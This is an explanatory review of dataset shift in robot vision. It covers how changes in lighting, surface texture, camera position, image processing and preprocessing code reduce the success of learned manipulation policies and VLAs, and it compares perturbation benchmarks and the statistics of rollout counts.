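# Dataset shift in robot vision: how changes in light, texture, speed and camera settings degrade deployed models, and how to detect them

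## What does a robot's vision model receive, and what is dataset shift?

Dataset shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. For a robot that works from camera images, the difference can come from the room, such as a new lamp or tablecloth, from the camera, or from the code that prepares each image for the model. The old and new images often look the same to a person, but the model's output can still change enough that a robot arm closes its gripper and misses the object.

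### Learned policies and how researchers score them

The model is a policy, which turns camera images and readings of the robot's own position into movement commands. Most policies of this kind are trained by imitation learning, usually in its simplest form, behaviour cloning. A person demonstrates a task by steering the robot by remote control while software records the images and movements. Training then adjusts the policy until its output for each recorded image comes close to what the person did. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025), a Toyota Research Institute study, puts the usual number of demonstrations at hundreds to thousands and describes policies cloned on a single task as brittle outside their training conditions.

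A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy built on a network that has already learned from images and text, and it also takes a written instruction. *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (Xie, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested a similar policy on a real robot. That policy takes an instruction such as "pick pepsi can" and the last six camera images, each 300 by 300 pixels, and outputs ten numbers, seven for the arm and gripper and three for the wheeled base. It was trained on more than 115,000 human demonstrations. The VLA π0.5, which recurs in this literature, has slots for three images of 224 by 224 pixels. The version that *Visible Touch* (2026) adapted to a single arm also takes eight numbers for the state of the hand and outputs one second of movement at a time.

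Researchers score a policy by running rollouts, each of which is one attempt at a task that counts as a success or a failure. Many published scores come from LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting butter in a basket or a wine bottle on top of a cabinet. In *vla-eval*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the standard test as four suites of ten tasks, with fifty rollouts per task, or 2,000 in all.

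### One image, from the lamp to the motors

Suppose the robot has to pick up a red can. Light from a lamp bounces off the can and passes through the camera's lens to the sensor. The lamp may be brighter or yellower than the one in the training room, and somebody may have knocked the camera a few degrees sideways. Exposure, the amount of light the sensor records, depends on shutter time, aperture and gain. Many cameras adjust these automatically to keep brightness steady, so the settings can differ between training and use even if nobody changed them.

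The image signal processor (ISP), a stage inside the camera, turns the sensor's raw readings into a colour picture by correcting white balance and colour, applying a tone curve and removing noise. Different camera models usually have different ISPs. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RawVLA*, point out that VLA research typically starts from the processed picture and treats the ISP as fixed and neutral, although it can throw away detail that the task needs.

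Next the picture is often compressed, for storage or for sending over a network, and a decoder turns the file back into pixels. Training images may have been compressed as JPEGs while the deployed robot's model receives uncompressed frames. The same file can also produce different pixels, because decoders differ in their arithmetic. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) built a version of the ImageNet photo collection to measure this, using three common decoders (Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg) and six ways of resizing. *SysNoise* (2023) extended this work to object detection and segmentation, and found that standard remedies such as data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, helped only a little.

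The remaining step is preprocessing, the code between the decoded picture and the model. Most of it is dull, which is partly why problems in it are easy to overlook.

- **Channel order.** An image array stores red, green and blue values in some order. Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues (2021), in *ML-EXray*, note that one well-known image classifier, MobileNet, takes red first and another, VGG, takes blue first.
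- **Orientation.** Many cameras store an upright shot sideways and add a tag with the needed turn. Shi and Gong (2026), in *Which Way Is Up?*, checked the official code of five models that reconstruct 3D scenes from photos, and four ignored the tag. LIBERO data has its own version of the trouble: one common dataset flips the simulator's images vertically, while the dataset in *Visible Touch* turns them by 180 degrees.
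- **Crop and resize.** The TRI LBM Team shrink every image to 256 by 342 pixels and cut out a 224-pixel square, at a random place in training and in the centre in use. That difference is deliberate and probably harmless, since the central square is one of those that training could have drawn. Code that skipped the resize and cropped the full-size frame would show the can larger, as if it stood nearer.
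- **Normalisation.** Pixels arrive as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and the code rescales them to the range used in training. MobileNet takes values from −1 to 1. If the code delivers 0 to 1, the effect is that of a washed-out picture, and recognition goes on working, only worse.

The model's vision encoder then converts the array into a long list of numbers, called encoder features, and the rest of the network turns these into an action. Differences can arise here too. Engineers often compress a network's weights from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers so that it runs on a small computer, and the compressed network does not compute exactly the same function as the original. Finally, the robot's controller has to read the output in the right units and frame of reference.

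### Dataset shift and covariate shift, formally

Write x for the input and y for the right output. For a policy, x is the image together with the robot's state and the instruction, and y is the action a competent operator would take. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives how often each pairing of the two occurs. Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), the book that introduced the term, define dataset shift as a difference in this joint distribution between training and test. The joint distribution splits into two factors:

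p(x, y) = p(y|x) · p(x)

so a shift can sit in either. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, went through a literature in which the same words had several meanings and proposed fixed ones. In covariate shift p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. In concept shift p(x) stays the same and p(y|x) changes, as when the owner of the robot decides that cans now belong on a different shelf.

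A new lamp looks like a clean case of covariate shift, because the pixels change but the can stays in the same place and the arm should make the same movement. As Amos Storkey points out in the opening chapter of the 2009 book, this would do no harm if the model had learned the true p(y|x) for every possible x. The harm arises because the policy has instead learned a function that fits the recorded images and could do almost anything on other images.

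The definition strains when applied to cameras, though. An image darker than every training image has no recorded y at all, so no data can confirm that its p(y|x) "stayed the same". The claim has to rest on the scene: someone standing by the table can see where the can is. Call the scene s. If the right action depends only on the scene, then

p(y|x) = Σ p(y|s) · p(s|x), summed over scenes s.

The right action for an image averages over all the scenes that could have produced it. A new lamp doesn't change p(y|s), the right action for a given scene, but it can change p(s|x), the probability that a given scene produced the image. In an overexposed image, pixels are plain white wherever the sensor has reached its maximum, so a can on the left of the white area gives the same array as a can on the right. The image no longer shows where the can is, and further training on such images would not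 recover that information. If white patches in training were always sheets of paper, then p(x) and p(y|x) have both changed. Moreno-Torres and colleagues mention that combination only for completeness, as rare and, in their view at the time, impossible to solve.

Real cases lie in between. In LIBERO simulations by Liu and colleagues, extreme overexposure cut π0.5's success rate from 96.75% to 21.75%. Replacing the ISP with a learned one raised it to 66.65% without changing the policy, so the simulated sensor readings still contained much of the information the policy needed.

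A software fault can change p(y|x) without destroying any information. Suppose a fault swaps the red and blue channels in images of a table with one red can and one blue can. An array that in training came from a table with the red can on the left now comes from one with the red can on the right, so the correct movement for "pick up the red can" is reversed. Nothing has shifted at the sensor, so whether a change counts as covariate shift depends on where along the path x is measured. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) examines a general form of this question: whether covariate shift remains covariate shift once the inputs carry less information. In the white patch example, it does not.

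### Why no error appears

A program that gives a policy an image with swapped colours keeps running, because the array still has the shape and number type that the code checks for. Qiu and colleagues write that such mismatches "will not trigger any run-time errors". Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton observe in *Failing Loudly* (2019) that machine learning systems tend to fail silently on inputs that well-designed software would flag.

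A neural network is a sequence of arithmetic operations that can run on any array of the right size, and a policy's last operation always produces an action. The policy has no output for "unfamiliar image" unless somebody adds one. Even a completely black image is valid input. For example, π0.5 has three image slots, and on a robot with two cameras the third contains only zeros, with a separate flag that marks it as empty.

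Before comparing its own model with a published one, *Visible Touch* tested the published model on the same LIBERO task with the images in four orientations, all of them valid input. The model succeeded in five out of five rollouts when the images were flipped vertically, and in zero out of five for each of the other three orientations (unflipped, mirrored and rotated by 180 degrees).

Shi and Gong tested whether a model's confidence drops on rotated photos, using the two 3D models whose performance fell most on them. A rotated photo got a lower confidence score than an upright one from the same set in 70% of comparisons for one model and 62% for the other, while chance would give 50%. Those models do not control robots, but the result gives little reason to rely on confidence alone.

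Careful teams miss such faults too. The TRI LBM Team finished its evaluations, including 1,800 rollouts on real robots, before discovering that its code had normalised some training data with statistics from the wrong data source. The fault affected robot poses and actions rather than pixels, and a later check in simulation showed that its effect was small under ordinary conditions. Documentation can also be incomplete. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), an attempt to reproduce another group's model, found the pixel normalisation only in the source code, so anyone who followed the released configuration file would get a "silently broken model".

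A robot's next image also depends on its last action, so one mistake can lead to another, whereas an image classifier's mistake on one photo doesn't affect the next. Suppose a shifted image makes the hand stop two centimetres left of the can. The next image then shows the hand where the demonstrators seldom put it, so the policy has fewer relevant examples to draw on and its next action is likely to be worse. Small errors can build up until the robot is in positions that its training data never contained. Choi and colleagues saw an extreme version of this in the policy's output. Some policies give each action as a target position and others as a small step from the current one, and both are lists of seven numbers. When the two were confused, positions accumulated, the arm moved off course and success was 0%.

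Drift is not inevitable, however. In most of the real-robot tasks in *Visible Touch*, the policies tried again after a missed grasp. The exception was a task with a transparent tube, in which a policy without touch sensing missed once and did not try again before time ran out.

### How much ten rollouts can tell

Because failures are silent, the usual way to find them is to count successes, and small counts are weak evidence. Treat each rollout as a coin toss with an unknown chance of success. For k successes in n rollouts, with p̂ = k/n and z = 1.96, the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval for that chance:

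[ p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z·√( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

A table in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on automated robot training, gives an interval of 0.40 to 0.89 for the true success rate after seven successes in ten trials, and 0.17 to 0.69 after four. If a robot drops from seven successes to four under a new lamp, the light may have badly degraded its performance, or the drop may be due to chance. Even ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate of 72%.

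The interval narrows slowly as rollouts are added. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, recommends at least 100 per task for comparing policies on single tasks, which gives an interval of about ten percentage points either way when the success rate is near 50%. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, gives the same figure for real robots. Real rollouts take staff time, and few groups run that many. The TRI LBM Team used 50 per task and condition on hardware and 200 in simulation, and Xie and colleagues averaged across 12. Very large effects can be detected with fewer rollouts. The five-out-of-five and zero-out-of-five scores in the orientation test have Wilson intervals of roughly 0.57 to 1 and 0 to 0.43, which do not overlap.

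The relevant sample size also depends on the claim. The survey notes that for claims about unfamiliar objects, it is the number of objects, not the number of rollouts. The same should apply to lighting, since a hundred rollouts under one new lamp are good evidence about that lamp but weak evidence about other lighting.

With 2,000 rollouts, a LIBERO score near 97% is accurate to within about one percentage point. But LIBERO scores have become a poor way to tell policies apart because they cluster near the top. In *GenPA* (2026), versions of one policy saved at different points in training all scored between 97% and just over 99%. The margin of error also applies only to the conditions tested. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) compared X-VLA and π0.5, which both succeed on about 98% of the standard starting arrangements in LIBERO's Object suite. On other arrangements, which a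 separate model handled well, π0.5 succeeded 89.5% of the time and X-VLA 22.1%.

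## Which visual changes reduce robot success the most?

A perturbation benchmark changes one part of a scene at a time, such as the lamp or the tablecloth, and measures how far a policy's success rate falls. Several groups have run such tests on robot arms since 2023, some in simulation and some on hardware. In most of them, moving the camera is among the most damaging changes, while changing the wall behind the table has little effect. Results for lighting are inconsistent, with one test ranking it near the top and another finding no measurable effect.

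### The same paper on the wall and on the counter

Xie and colleagues tested the can-picking policy from the previous section at a counter with an acrylic wall behind it, and changed five things in turn. They shone LEDs through coloured filters, which tinted the scene and cast new shadows. They replaced the distractors, the objects on the counter that the robot should leave alone. They turned the robot's head so that its camera saw the counter from a new angle. In the last two tests, they put patterned paper on the wall and then on the counter. They ran 12 rollouts for each new lamp setting, set of distractors, camera angle or paper, two for each of six items to pick up.

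The policy succeeded in 91.7% of rollouts when nothing was changed. A new camera angle reduced its success rate the most, to 45.8%, followed by new paper on the counter (52.8%), new distractors (80.6%), new lighting (83.3%) and new paper on the wall (88.9%).

The robot succeeded in 19 of 36 rollouts with the counter change and 11 of 24 with the camera change. The Wilson intervals (0.37 to 0.68 and 0.28 to 0.65) overlap almost completely, so these results don't show which change is worse. The evidence that the counter change is worse than the wall change is much stronger, because the same paper was used in both places and the interval for the wall starts at 0.75.

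The training data partly explains this. The demonstrations showed the robot against many backgrounds, but on only three tables and with its head at one fixed angle. To control this, the same group built Factor World, a simulation with 19 tasks and 11 factors. They trained small policies on three of the tasks, in 5 to 100 environments that each had a random value for every factor, and tested them in 100 environments with new values for one factor. They measured the generalisation gap, which is the success rate in the training environments minus the rate in the changed ones.

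Camera position was again the hardest factor, level with object texture, which the real-robot test had left out. Table texture was also hard. Background, the easiest factor on the real robot, was harder than distractors and lighting in this test. The size of the gaps depended heavily on how varied the training was. With five training environments the largest gap was 0.4, and with 100 every gap was below 0.1. A ranking of factors therefore depends partly on what the training data held constant.

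### Moving the camera

Turning the camera shifts everything in the image. If the camera is one metre from the table and turns by 5 degrees, each object appears to shift by about nine centimetres (tan 5° × 1 m), more than the width of a can. A policy that has learned to match image positions to arm positions will then reach for the wrong spot. New wallpaper also changes many pixels, but it doesn't move the can in the image.

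Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten VLAs on altered versions of the LIBERO tasks. They varied seven factors: the external camera, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the light, the background, image noise and the layout of the objects. The benchmark has 10,030 altered tasks. To vary the camera, they moved it up to twice as far away, moved it to another point on a sphere around the scene (within cones of 15 to 75 degrees), or turned it in place by 2 to 10 degrees.

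Averaged over the ten models, camera changes reduced the success rate by 62 percentage points. An unfamiliar starting pose reduced it by 60, though this is more a change in the robot than in its surroundings. Noise reduced it by 40 points, changes in light and layout by about 30 each, changes in instruction wording by 25, and changes in background by 23.

Losses from camera changes vary widely around the average, from 19 points for π0-FAST to 91 for UniVLA. Some of this variation comes from whether a model also uses a camera on the robot's wrist. Under camera changes, the version of OpenVLA-OFT with an external camera and a wrist camera succeeded in 59.7% of rollouts, compared with 16.8% for a version with only the external camera. The benchmark moves only the external camera, so the wrist camera's images stay familiar. When Fei and colleagues replaced the external image with a black frame,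 three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of rollouts. But camera changes cut the success of the VLA π0 from 94.2% to 15.8% even though it has a wrist camera.

Relying on the wrist camera makes a policy vulnerable when that camera moves. *RoboLab* tested three related VLAs, all fine-tuned on DROID, a large collection of demonstrations with a real arm, on two simple simulated tasks with a banana, a cube and a bowl. π0.5 succeeded in 85% of rollouts with the external camera displaced and 60% with the wrist camera displaced. The corresponding rates were 45% and 25% for π0-FAST, and 50% and 10% for π0. If a benchmark never moves the wrist camera, a high score on its camera tests is therefore weak evidence that a robot will cope when its wrist camera is knocked.

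Depth cameras offer another way to protect a policy when a camera moves. *THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) trained policies on 20 simulated tasks, with 100 unaltered demonstrations per task, and tested them under 14 kinds of change, with 25 episodes for each task and change. The camera test moved three cameras by up to 10 centimetres and turned them by up to about 3 degrees. This was among the most damaging changes for two policies that work from flat images, but it had little effect on two that also use depth, PerAct and RVT. PerAct sorts the coloured points its cameras measure into a 3D grid of the workspace, while RVT redraws the scene from its own virtual viewpoints. Both policies' inputs stay much the same when a camera moves, provided the software has the camera's new position and angle. If someone knocks a camera and nobody recalibrates it, that protection is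 lost.

Small camera movements may not reduce success. *RoboCasa-Shift* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GR00T N1.5, a VLA from NVIDIA, on four long simulated kitchen tasks, such as soaking a pan and washing lettuce. These were the only tasks of 16 screened on which the policy succeeded at least 12 times in 20. Each task had 20 starting situations, and each situation ran once unchanged and once under each of 12 changed conditions, with the same random seed, for a total of 1,040 rollouts. Success without changes was 73.8%. Turning the external camera by up to 2 degrees made no net difference, while turning it by up to 6 degrees lowered success by 18.8 percentage points and by up to 10 degrees lowered it by 13.8. The smaller drop at up to 10 degrees is probably due to chance, since each level had only 80 rollouts.

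More varied training removes much of the problem, at least in simulation. When Fei and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 demonstrations from altered scenes, its success under camera changes rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. Its success from unfamiliar starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%, so these remained a bigger weakness than camera changes.

In later models without that training, camera changes still usually reduce success the most. *What Makes an Efficient VLA?* (Sun, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of a VLA that were trained on the same data and differed only in the part that produces actions. Of the seven LIBERO-Plus factors, five versions scored lowest on camera changes, and the other three scored lowest on noise and second lowest on camera changes. The best version overall, EffVLA, reached 68.3% on camera changes and 79.8% across all seven factors.

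Overall scores have since risen. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a total score of 84.6% for π0.5, and *ΔWAM* (2026) reaches 87.8%. ΔWAM improved most on starting poses, where it scored 96.2%, but remained weak on viewpoint changes.

### Table, wall and object surfaces

"Texture" covers several surfaces, and benchmarks divide them up differently. In *Mask World Model*, Lou, Chi and colleagues (2026) used a real arm with an external and a wrist camera to test what they call a new background. This was a new tablecloth, so it corresponds to the paper on the counter in the 2023 study, not the paper on the wall. They also made the light dimmer or brighter and swapped the objects for ones of the same shape in other colours. Three policies, each trained on 50 demonstrations per task, did 20 rollouts on each of four tasks, or 80 per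 policy and condition.

The tablecloth was the worst change for all three policies. It cut π0's success rate from 38.8% to 13.8% and GE-ACT's from 23.8% to 3.8%. The group's own policy had learned to predict the future outlines of the arm and objects instead of future pixels, a design meant to discard texture. It kept the largest share of its original success rate but still fell from 67.5% to 27.5%. The order of the other two changes depended on the policy. New object colours hurt the group's policy more than changed light did (42.5% against 56.3% success), while π0 did worse with changed light (17.5%) than with new colours (26.3%). For π0, the tablecloth was only slightly worse than the changed light, with 11 successes in 80 attempts against 14.

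Changing the surface of objects has sharply reduced robot success in almost every study that tried it. In Factor World, these changes were about as hard for robots as changes in camera position. Pumacay and colleagues found that the three most damaging of their 14 changes were distractors, lighting and the colour of the object to be handled, and a test on a real arm gave consistent results. However, repainting an object, unlike changing the tablecloth, can make it unclear whether it is still the object that the instruction names.

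LIBERO-Plus leaves the task's objects in their original colours. Its background factor mixes new walls with new table or floor surfaces, and recent models score close to the maximum on it, with EffVLA at 96.7% and *ΔWAM* at 94.1%. Those scores don't measure how well the models handle repainted objects. None of these benchmarks changes the look of the robot's own gripper either, although a wrist camera shows it for most of a task.

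### Why networks rely on texture

Robert Geirhos and colleagues brought the subject to prominence in 2019 with a study of image classifiers. They made pictures in which shape and texture disagree, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin, and recorded which of the two decided the answer:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People identified objects mostly by shape, while standard networks trained on ImageNet relied mostly on texture. Repainting the training photos in the styles of random paintings made texture useless as a clue, and networks trained on these images relied more on shape and were more robust.

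The likely reason is that training rewards any pattern that predicts the right output. Fur is recognisable from a small patch in almost any photo of a cat, whereas the outline changes with pose and has to be pieced together from the whole image. Policies trained by imitation are more likely to rely on such patterns, because all the demonstrations for a task may show one table. A policy can then use the table's grain as a landmark as easily as the can, and nothing in training penalises it for doing so. This would also explain why the counter matters more than the wall, since the counter borders the objects in every image.

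Shape bias correlated with robustness to visual changes among ResNets, the older convolutional type of network, but barely did among vision transformers, the type that most VLAs now use. Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023) found this in *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?* They froze 15 pretrained vision encoders, trained small policies on top for ten simulated tasks, and then changed the light, textures and distractors.

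For the transformers, a better predictor was how well the network's attention separates objects from their surroundings. Burns and colleagues measured this with the Jaccard index, which is the area shared by the attention map and the object's true outline, divided by the area they cover together. Encoders with high scores kept more of their success under the changes, including added distractors.

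Pretraining on robot-like data did not help in itself. The best encoder designed for manipulation ranked seventh of the 15 under changed conditions, and the success rate of one trained on videos of people handling objects fell from 39.9% to 6.6%. A hardware test weakly supported this finding. In ten attempts to pick up a screwdriver from new positions under light from a new direction, an ordinary encoder with a high attention score succeeded four times, and one designed for control never succeeded.

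Varied robot demonstrations helped the 2023 real-robot policy handle visual changes. About 65% of its demonstrations came from other settings and tasks, such as opening a fridge. When Xie and colleagues left those out, success on the unchanged counter stayed about the same but fell considerably under the changes. Randomly cropping the training images also helped with new table textures. This surprised them because cropping changes positions in the image but not textures.

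Some recent VLAs seem much less sensitive to texture. On new table textures in *RoboLab*, π0.5 succeeded in 87.5% of rollouts, π0-FAST in 60% and π0 in 22.5%. All three had the same fine-tuning data, so the difference must come from their earlier training or their design. The π0 figure is hard to interpret because π0 succeeded in only 5% of rollouts across the whole benchmark, without any deliberate changes. None of these studies tests π0.5 on a real table with a new tablecloth, so they don't show how much of the improvement carries over to real robots.

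### Lighting

The studies disagree about lighting. Pumacay and colleagues found it to be one of the three most damaging changes. In *RoboLab*, π0.5 succeeded in 90% to 100% of rollouts under new colour temperatures, strong moving shadows and a 500-fold range of brightness. Wang and colleagues found no lighting effect larger than 2.5 points in either direction, which is within the margin of error. On real arms, lighting changes reduced the 2023 policy's success rate by 8 points and π0's by more than half.

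One cause is that "lighting" covers different changes. In their kitchen tests, Wang and colleagues only dim the lamps, to 80%, 60% and 40% of normal. Pumacay and colleagues change the light's colour by drawing its red, green and blue values at random between 0 and 0.5, which can tint the scene strongly or leave it nearly dark. Coloured light also changes the apparent colour of every object, and object colour was one of the most damaging factors in their tests. LIBERO-Plus groups changes in the light's colour, direction, highlights and shadows under a single heading. In all of these simulations, no real camera adjusts its exposure to the new light before the image reaches the model.

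Camera layout also affects how much success drops when the lighting changes. Under the lighting changes in LIBERO-Plus, OpenVLA-OFT lost 11 points with a wrist camera and 27 without one. Fei and colleagues suggest that the close-up view changes less than the external one when the light changes. OpenVLA, Nora and WorldVLA, which use only an external camera, lost between 50 and 72 points, far more than OpenVLA-OFT lost with the same single view, so the lack of a wrist camera cannot account for all of their loss.

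The rest comes from the models and their training, which can make an extreme difference. With moving shadows in *RoboLab*, π0.5 succeeded every time and π0 never did. Sun and colleagues trained two versions of one network that differ only in whether the action-producing part runs once or four times for each output. Under new lighting, the single-run version scored 74.0% and the four-run version 99.0%. Each score comes from one training run and a fraction of roughly 1,000 rollouts, so chance differences in training may explain some of the 25-point gap, but it is too large to be sampling error alone.

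Even the choice of test scenes can change a model's score. Nora succeeded in 31.0% of the lighting tests in Fei and colleagues' first analysis. It succeeded in 45.7% of those in their final benchmark, for which they filtered and rebalanced the tasks.

Changing the light can affect individual rollouts even when the average effect is small. In the kitchen tests, 18 of 80 rollouts at the dimmest setting ended differently from their matched rollouts in unchanged light. Ten went from success to failure and eight from failure to success, a net loss of two successes. Many of these were probably borderline cases in which any slight disturbance would have changed the outcome.

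### Noise and blur

Fewer studies degrade the image itself, but doing so can make a policy fail every time. Wang and colleagues applied Gaussian blur with widths of 1, 2 and 4 to the images from every camera, and success fell by 18.8, 51.3 and 73.8 percentage points. At the largest width, no rollout succeeded, and the 59 that had succeeded without blur all failed before reaching even the first intermediate goal, such as getting an object to the sink. Their camera test, by contrast, left the wrist view unchanged, so the policy always had one familiar image.

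Noise also affects models differently even when they otherwise perform similarly. The noise tests in LIBERO-Plus, which include blur and colour jitter, lowered π0's score by 15 points and UniVLA's by 70. Among more recent models, π0.5 scores 86.7% on these tests, according to *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*. EffVLA scores only 66.1%, although it beats its rivals on most other factors. A simpler version from the same study, which uses a small, plain network to produce actions, scored 79.4%.

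### Several changes at once

A robot that moves to another room gets a new table, new lamps and a new wall all at once. Xie and colleagues found that the effects of two changes mostly did not add together. The real robot's success rate was 55.6% with new counter paper and new wallpaper, and 52.8% with new counter paper alone. In Factor World, the result for 16 of 21 pairs was within 6% of the result for the harder change alone.

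Fei and colleagues found the opposite for OpenVLA-OFT. Two changes together consistently reduced success more than they would have if they acted independently. Under independence, the remaining shares of success multiply, so two changes that each leave 80% would together leave 64%. The two studies differ in model, data and severity, and neither establishes which pattern is typical.

When all the changes were applied at once, the success rates of the policies tested by Pumacay and colleagues fell by at least 75%. PerAct's fell from 34.5% to 6.4%. Training PerAct on fully altered scenes raised its success rate to only 27.5%, so part of the original drop occurred because the altered tasks are harder, even for a policy that has seen such scenes.

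### The rankings side by side

The table lists only changes to what the cameras see. Percentages are success rates unless marked as losses.

| Study | Policy and setting | Rollouts | Most to least damaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, hardware | One policy, real arm | 24 to 36 per factor | Camera 45.8%, table texture 52.8%, distractors 80.6%, lighting 83.3%, background 88.9% (unchanged: 91.7%) |
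| Xie and colleagues, Factor World | Small policies, simulation | 100 test environments per factor | Camera and object texture, then table texture, then background, then distractors and lighting |
| Pumacay and colleagues, flat images | Two policies, simulation | 25 per task and factor | Object colour, light colour, textures and camera (no clear order) |
| Pumacay and colleagues, with depth | Two policies, simulation | 25 per task and factor | Object, table and light colour and distractors (no clear order); camera has little effect |
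| Fei and colleagues | Mean of ten VLAs, simulation | 10,030 tasks in the full benchmark | Losses in points: camera 62, noise 40, lighting 30, background 23 |
| Sun and colleagues | EffVLA, simulation | About 1,000 over seven factors | Noise 66.1%, camera 68.3%, background 96.7%, lighting 97.4% |
| *RoboLab* | π0.5, real training data, simulated test | 10 per task | Wrist camera 60%, external camera and background 85%, table texture 87.5%, lighting 90% to 100% |
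| Lou and colleagues | Their own policy, real arm | 80 per condition | Tablecloth 27.5%, object colour 42.5%, lighting 56.3% (unchanged: 67.5%) |
| Wang and colleagues | GR00T N1.5, simulation | 80 per condition | Largest losses in points: blur 73.8, camera 18.8, lighting 2.5 |

The rows cannot simply be averaged because there is no common scale for severity. Ten degrees of camera rotation and a lamp at 40% are both "level 3" in the kitchen tests, but Wang and colleagues warn that equal levels of different factors are not physically equivalent. Choosing different levels can produce almost any ranking. The weakest blur (width 1) and a camera turn of up to 6 degrees each lower success by 18.8 points, so a benchmark using those settings would show equal harm. With the strongest blur and the same camera turn, it would show blur to be four times as harmful.

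Fei and colleagues set the five difficulty levels in LIBERO-Plus by how often four reference models succeeded, so the levels don't measure how far the camera moved or how much the light changed.

The studies also measure loss differently. Pumacay and colleagues report it as a share of the original success rate, while most of the others report percentage points. With the new tablecloth, GE-ACT lost 20 points, or 84% of its original success rate, and the policy of Lou and colleagues lost 40 points, or 59%. GE-ACT therefore looks sturdier when loss is measured in points but more fragile when it is measured as a share. The choice of measure does not change the order of factors for a single policy, but it can change comparisons across rows of the table.

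Someone who runs a robot also needs to know how often each change happens. If p(s) is the probability that a factor is at severity s on a given day, the average cost of that factor is

expected loss = Σ p(s) · [success when unchanged − success at severity s], summed over severities s.

If a camera bolted to a frame gets knocked by 6 degrees on one day in a hundred, and the robot's success falls by 18.8 points on those days, the average loss over all days is about 0.2 points. If afternoon sun lowers the same robot's success by only 5 points but occurs every other day, the average loss is 2.5 points. The benchmarks measure the loss at a few chosen severities, but none of these studies measures how often each change occurs, which depends on the site.

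Across most of these differences, moving the camera clearly reduces success more than a new wall or a change in lighting does, for policies that work from flat images. This holds for all ten models tested by Fei and colleagues, all eight versions tested by Sun and colleagues, and the 2023 policy on real hardware. The clearest exception is π0 in *RoboLab*, which failed under almost everything. The results for Pumacay and colleagues' flat-image policies neither support nor contradict this ordering, since coloured light and a moved camera are both among their worst changes. The ordering does not apply to policies with calibrated depth cameras.

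There is less evidence that the surface under the objects matters more than the wall behind them, and it comes mainly from the patterned paper and Factor World. The tablecloth results are consistent with this, but Lou and colleagues did not change the wall, and π0.5 did about equally well in simulation whether the surface or the wall changed. Changes in object colour and texture probably reduce success about as much as changes to the table surface, or more. Lighting cannot be ranked without knowing whether its colour or brightness changes, by how much, and for which model and cameras.

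## How do light and camera settings change what the model sees?

A robot's camera images depend on the camera's settings as well as the light in the room. In one test on a low-cost arm, an 11.5-fold drop in room light darkened the main camera's images by only 3%, most likely because the camera adjusted its own exposure, and the robot succeeded about as often as before. In another test, on a robot whose cameras kept fixed settings, dim light produced nearly black images and every attempt failed. Automatic adjustment keeps brightness steady but changes other properties of the images, such as blur or noise.

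### Shutter time, aperture and gain

The scene and three camera settings determine how large a raw sensor reading is. Roughly,

x = k · L · t · g / N²

where x is the reading as a fraction of the sensor's maximum, L is the brightness of the surface, t is the shutter time, g is the gain, N is the f-number of the lens and k is a constant for the camera. Photographers count changes in light in stops, and one stop is a doubling or halving. If the lamps dim by a factor of 11.5, every reading falls by log₂ 11.5, or about 3.5 stops, unless one of the three settings makes up for it.

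A longer shutter time collects more light but blurs anything that moves, such as the robot's arm. If the light falls by a factor of about 11.5, a camera that was using 1/300 of a second would need about 1/26 to compensate. A camera that takes 30 images a second cannot keep its shutter open that long, because its limit is 1/30 of a second. Some cameras lower their frame rate in dim light to allow a longer shutter time, but the policy then receives fewer new images per second. Many lamps on 50 Hz mains also flicker 100 times a second. If the shutter time doesn't cover a whole number of flickers, the image can show bands or vary in brightness from frame to frame.

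A wider aperture lets in more light and has a lower f-number, so the same correction would mean opening an f/4 lens to about f/1.2. This also makes the depth of field, the range of distances that are in focus, shallower, so a can in the middle of the table might stay sharp while the shelf behind it blurs. Webcams usually have a fixed aperture, so this difference tends to appear when somebody replaces a camera, not when the light changes. On the real robot that Liu and colleagues used, the external camera has an f/2.8 lens and the wrist cameras have f/4 lenses. The group had to adjust the sensor gain before all three cameras gave equally bright readings of the same room.

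Gain, which consumer cameras label ISO, multiplies the signal after the sensor has collected the light. It brightens the image without adding blur, but it also multiplies the noise. Some of that noise comes from random variation in the number of photons that reach each pixel, and some comes from the electronics. In dim light the signal shrinks faster than the noise, so an image that gain has restored to normal brightness is grainier than one taken in good light.

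### White balance, tone curve and clipping

White balance multiplies the red, green and blue readings by separate factors so that grey objects come out grey. If a grey card under a warm lamp gives readings of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25, factors of 0.8, 1 and 1.6 bring all three to 0.4. If daylight then replaces the lamp and the card reads 0.4 in every colour, the same factors give 0.32, 0.4 and 0.64, and the whole image takes on a blue tint.

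The tone curve decides how the ISP spreads dark, middling and bright readings over the range of the final picture. In their tests, Liu and colleagues changed it with a single contrast parameter c:

logit(L′) = logit(0.18) + c · [logit(L) − logit(0.18)], where logit(L) = ln(L / (1 − L))

L is a pixel's brightness before the change, L′ is its brightness after, and 0.18 is a mid-grey that stays fixed. Setting c = 1 changes nothing. With c = 0.34, a dark object goes from 0.05 to about 0.12 and a bright one from 0.6 to about 0.29. The bright object was twelve times as bright as the dark one and is now only two and a half times as bright, so the picture looks flat.

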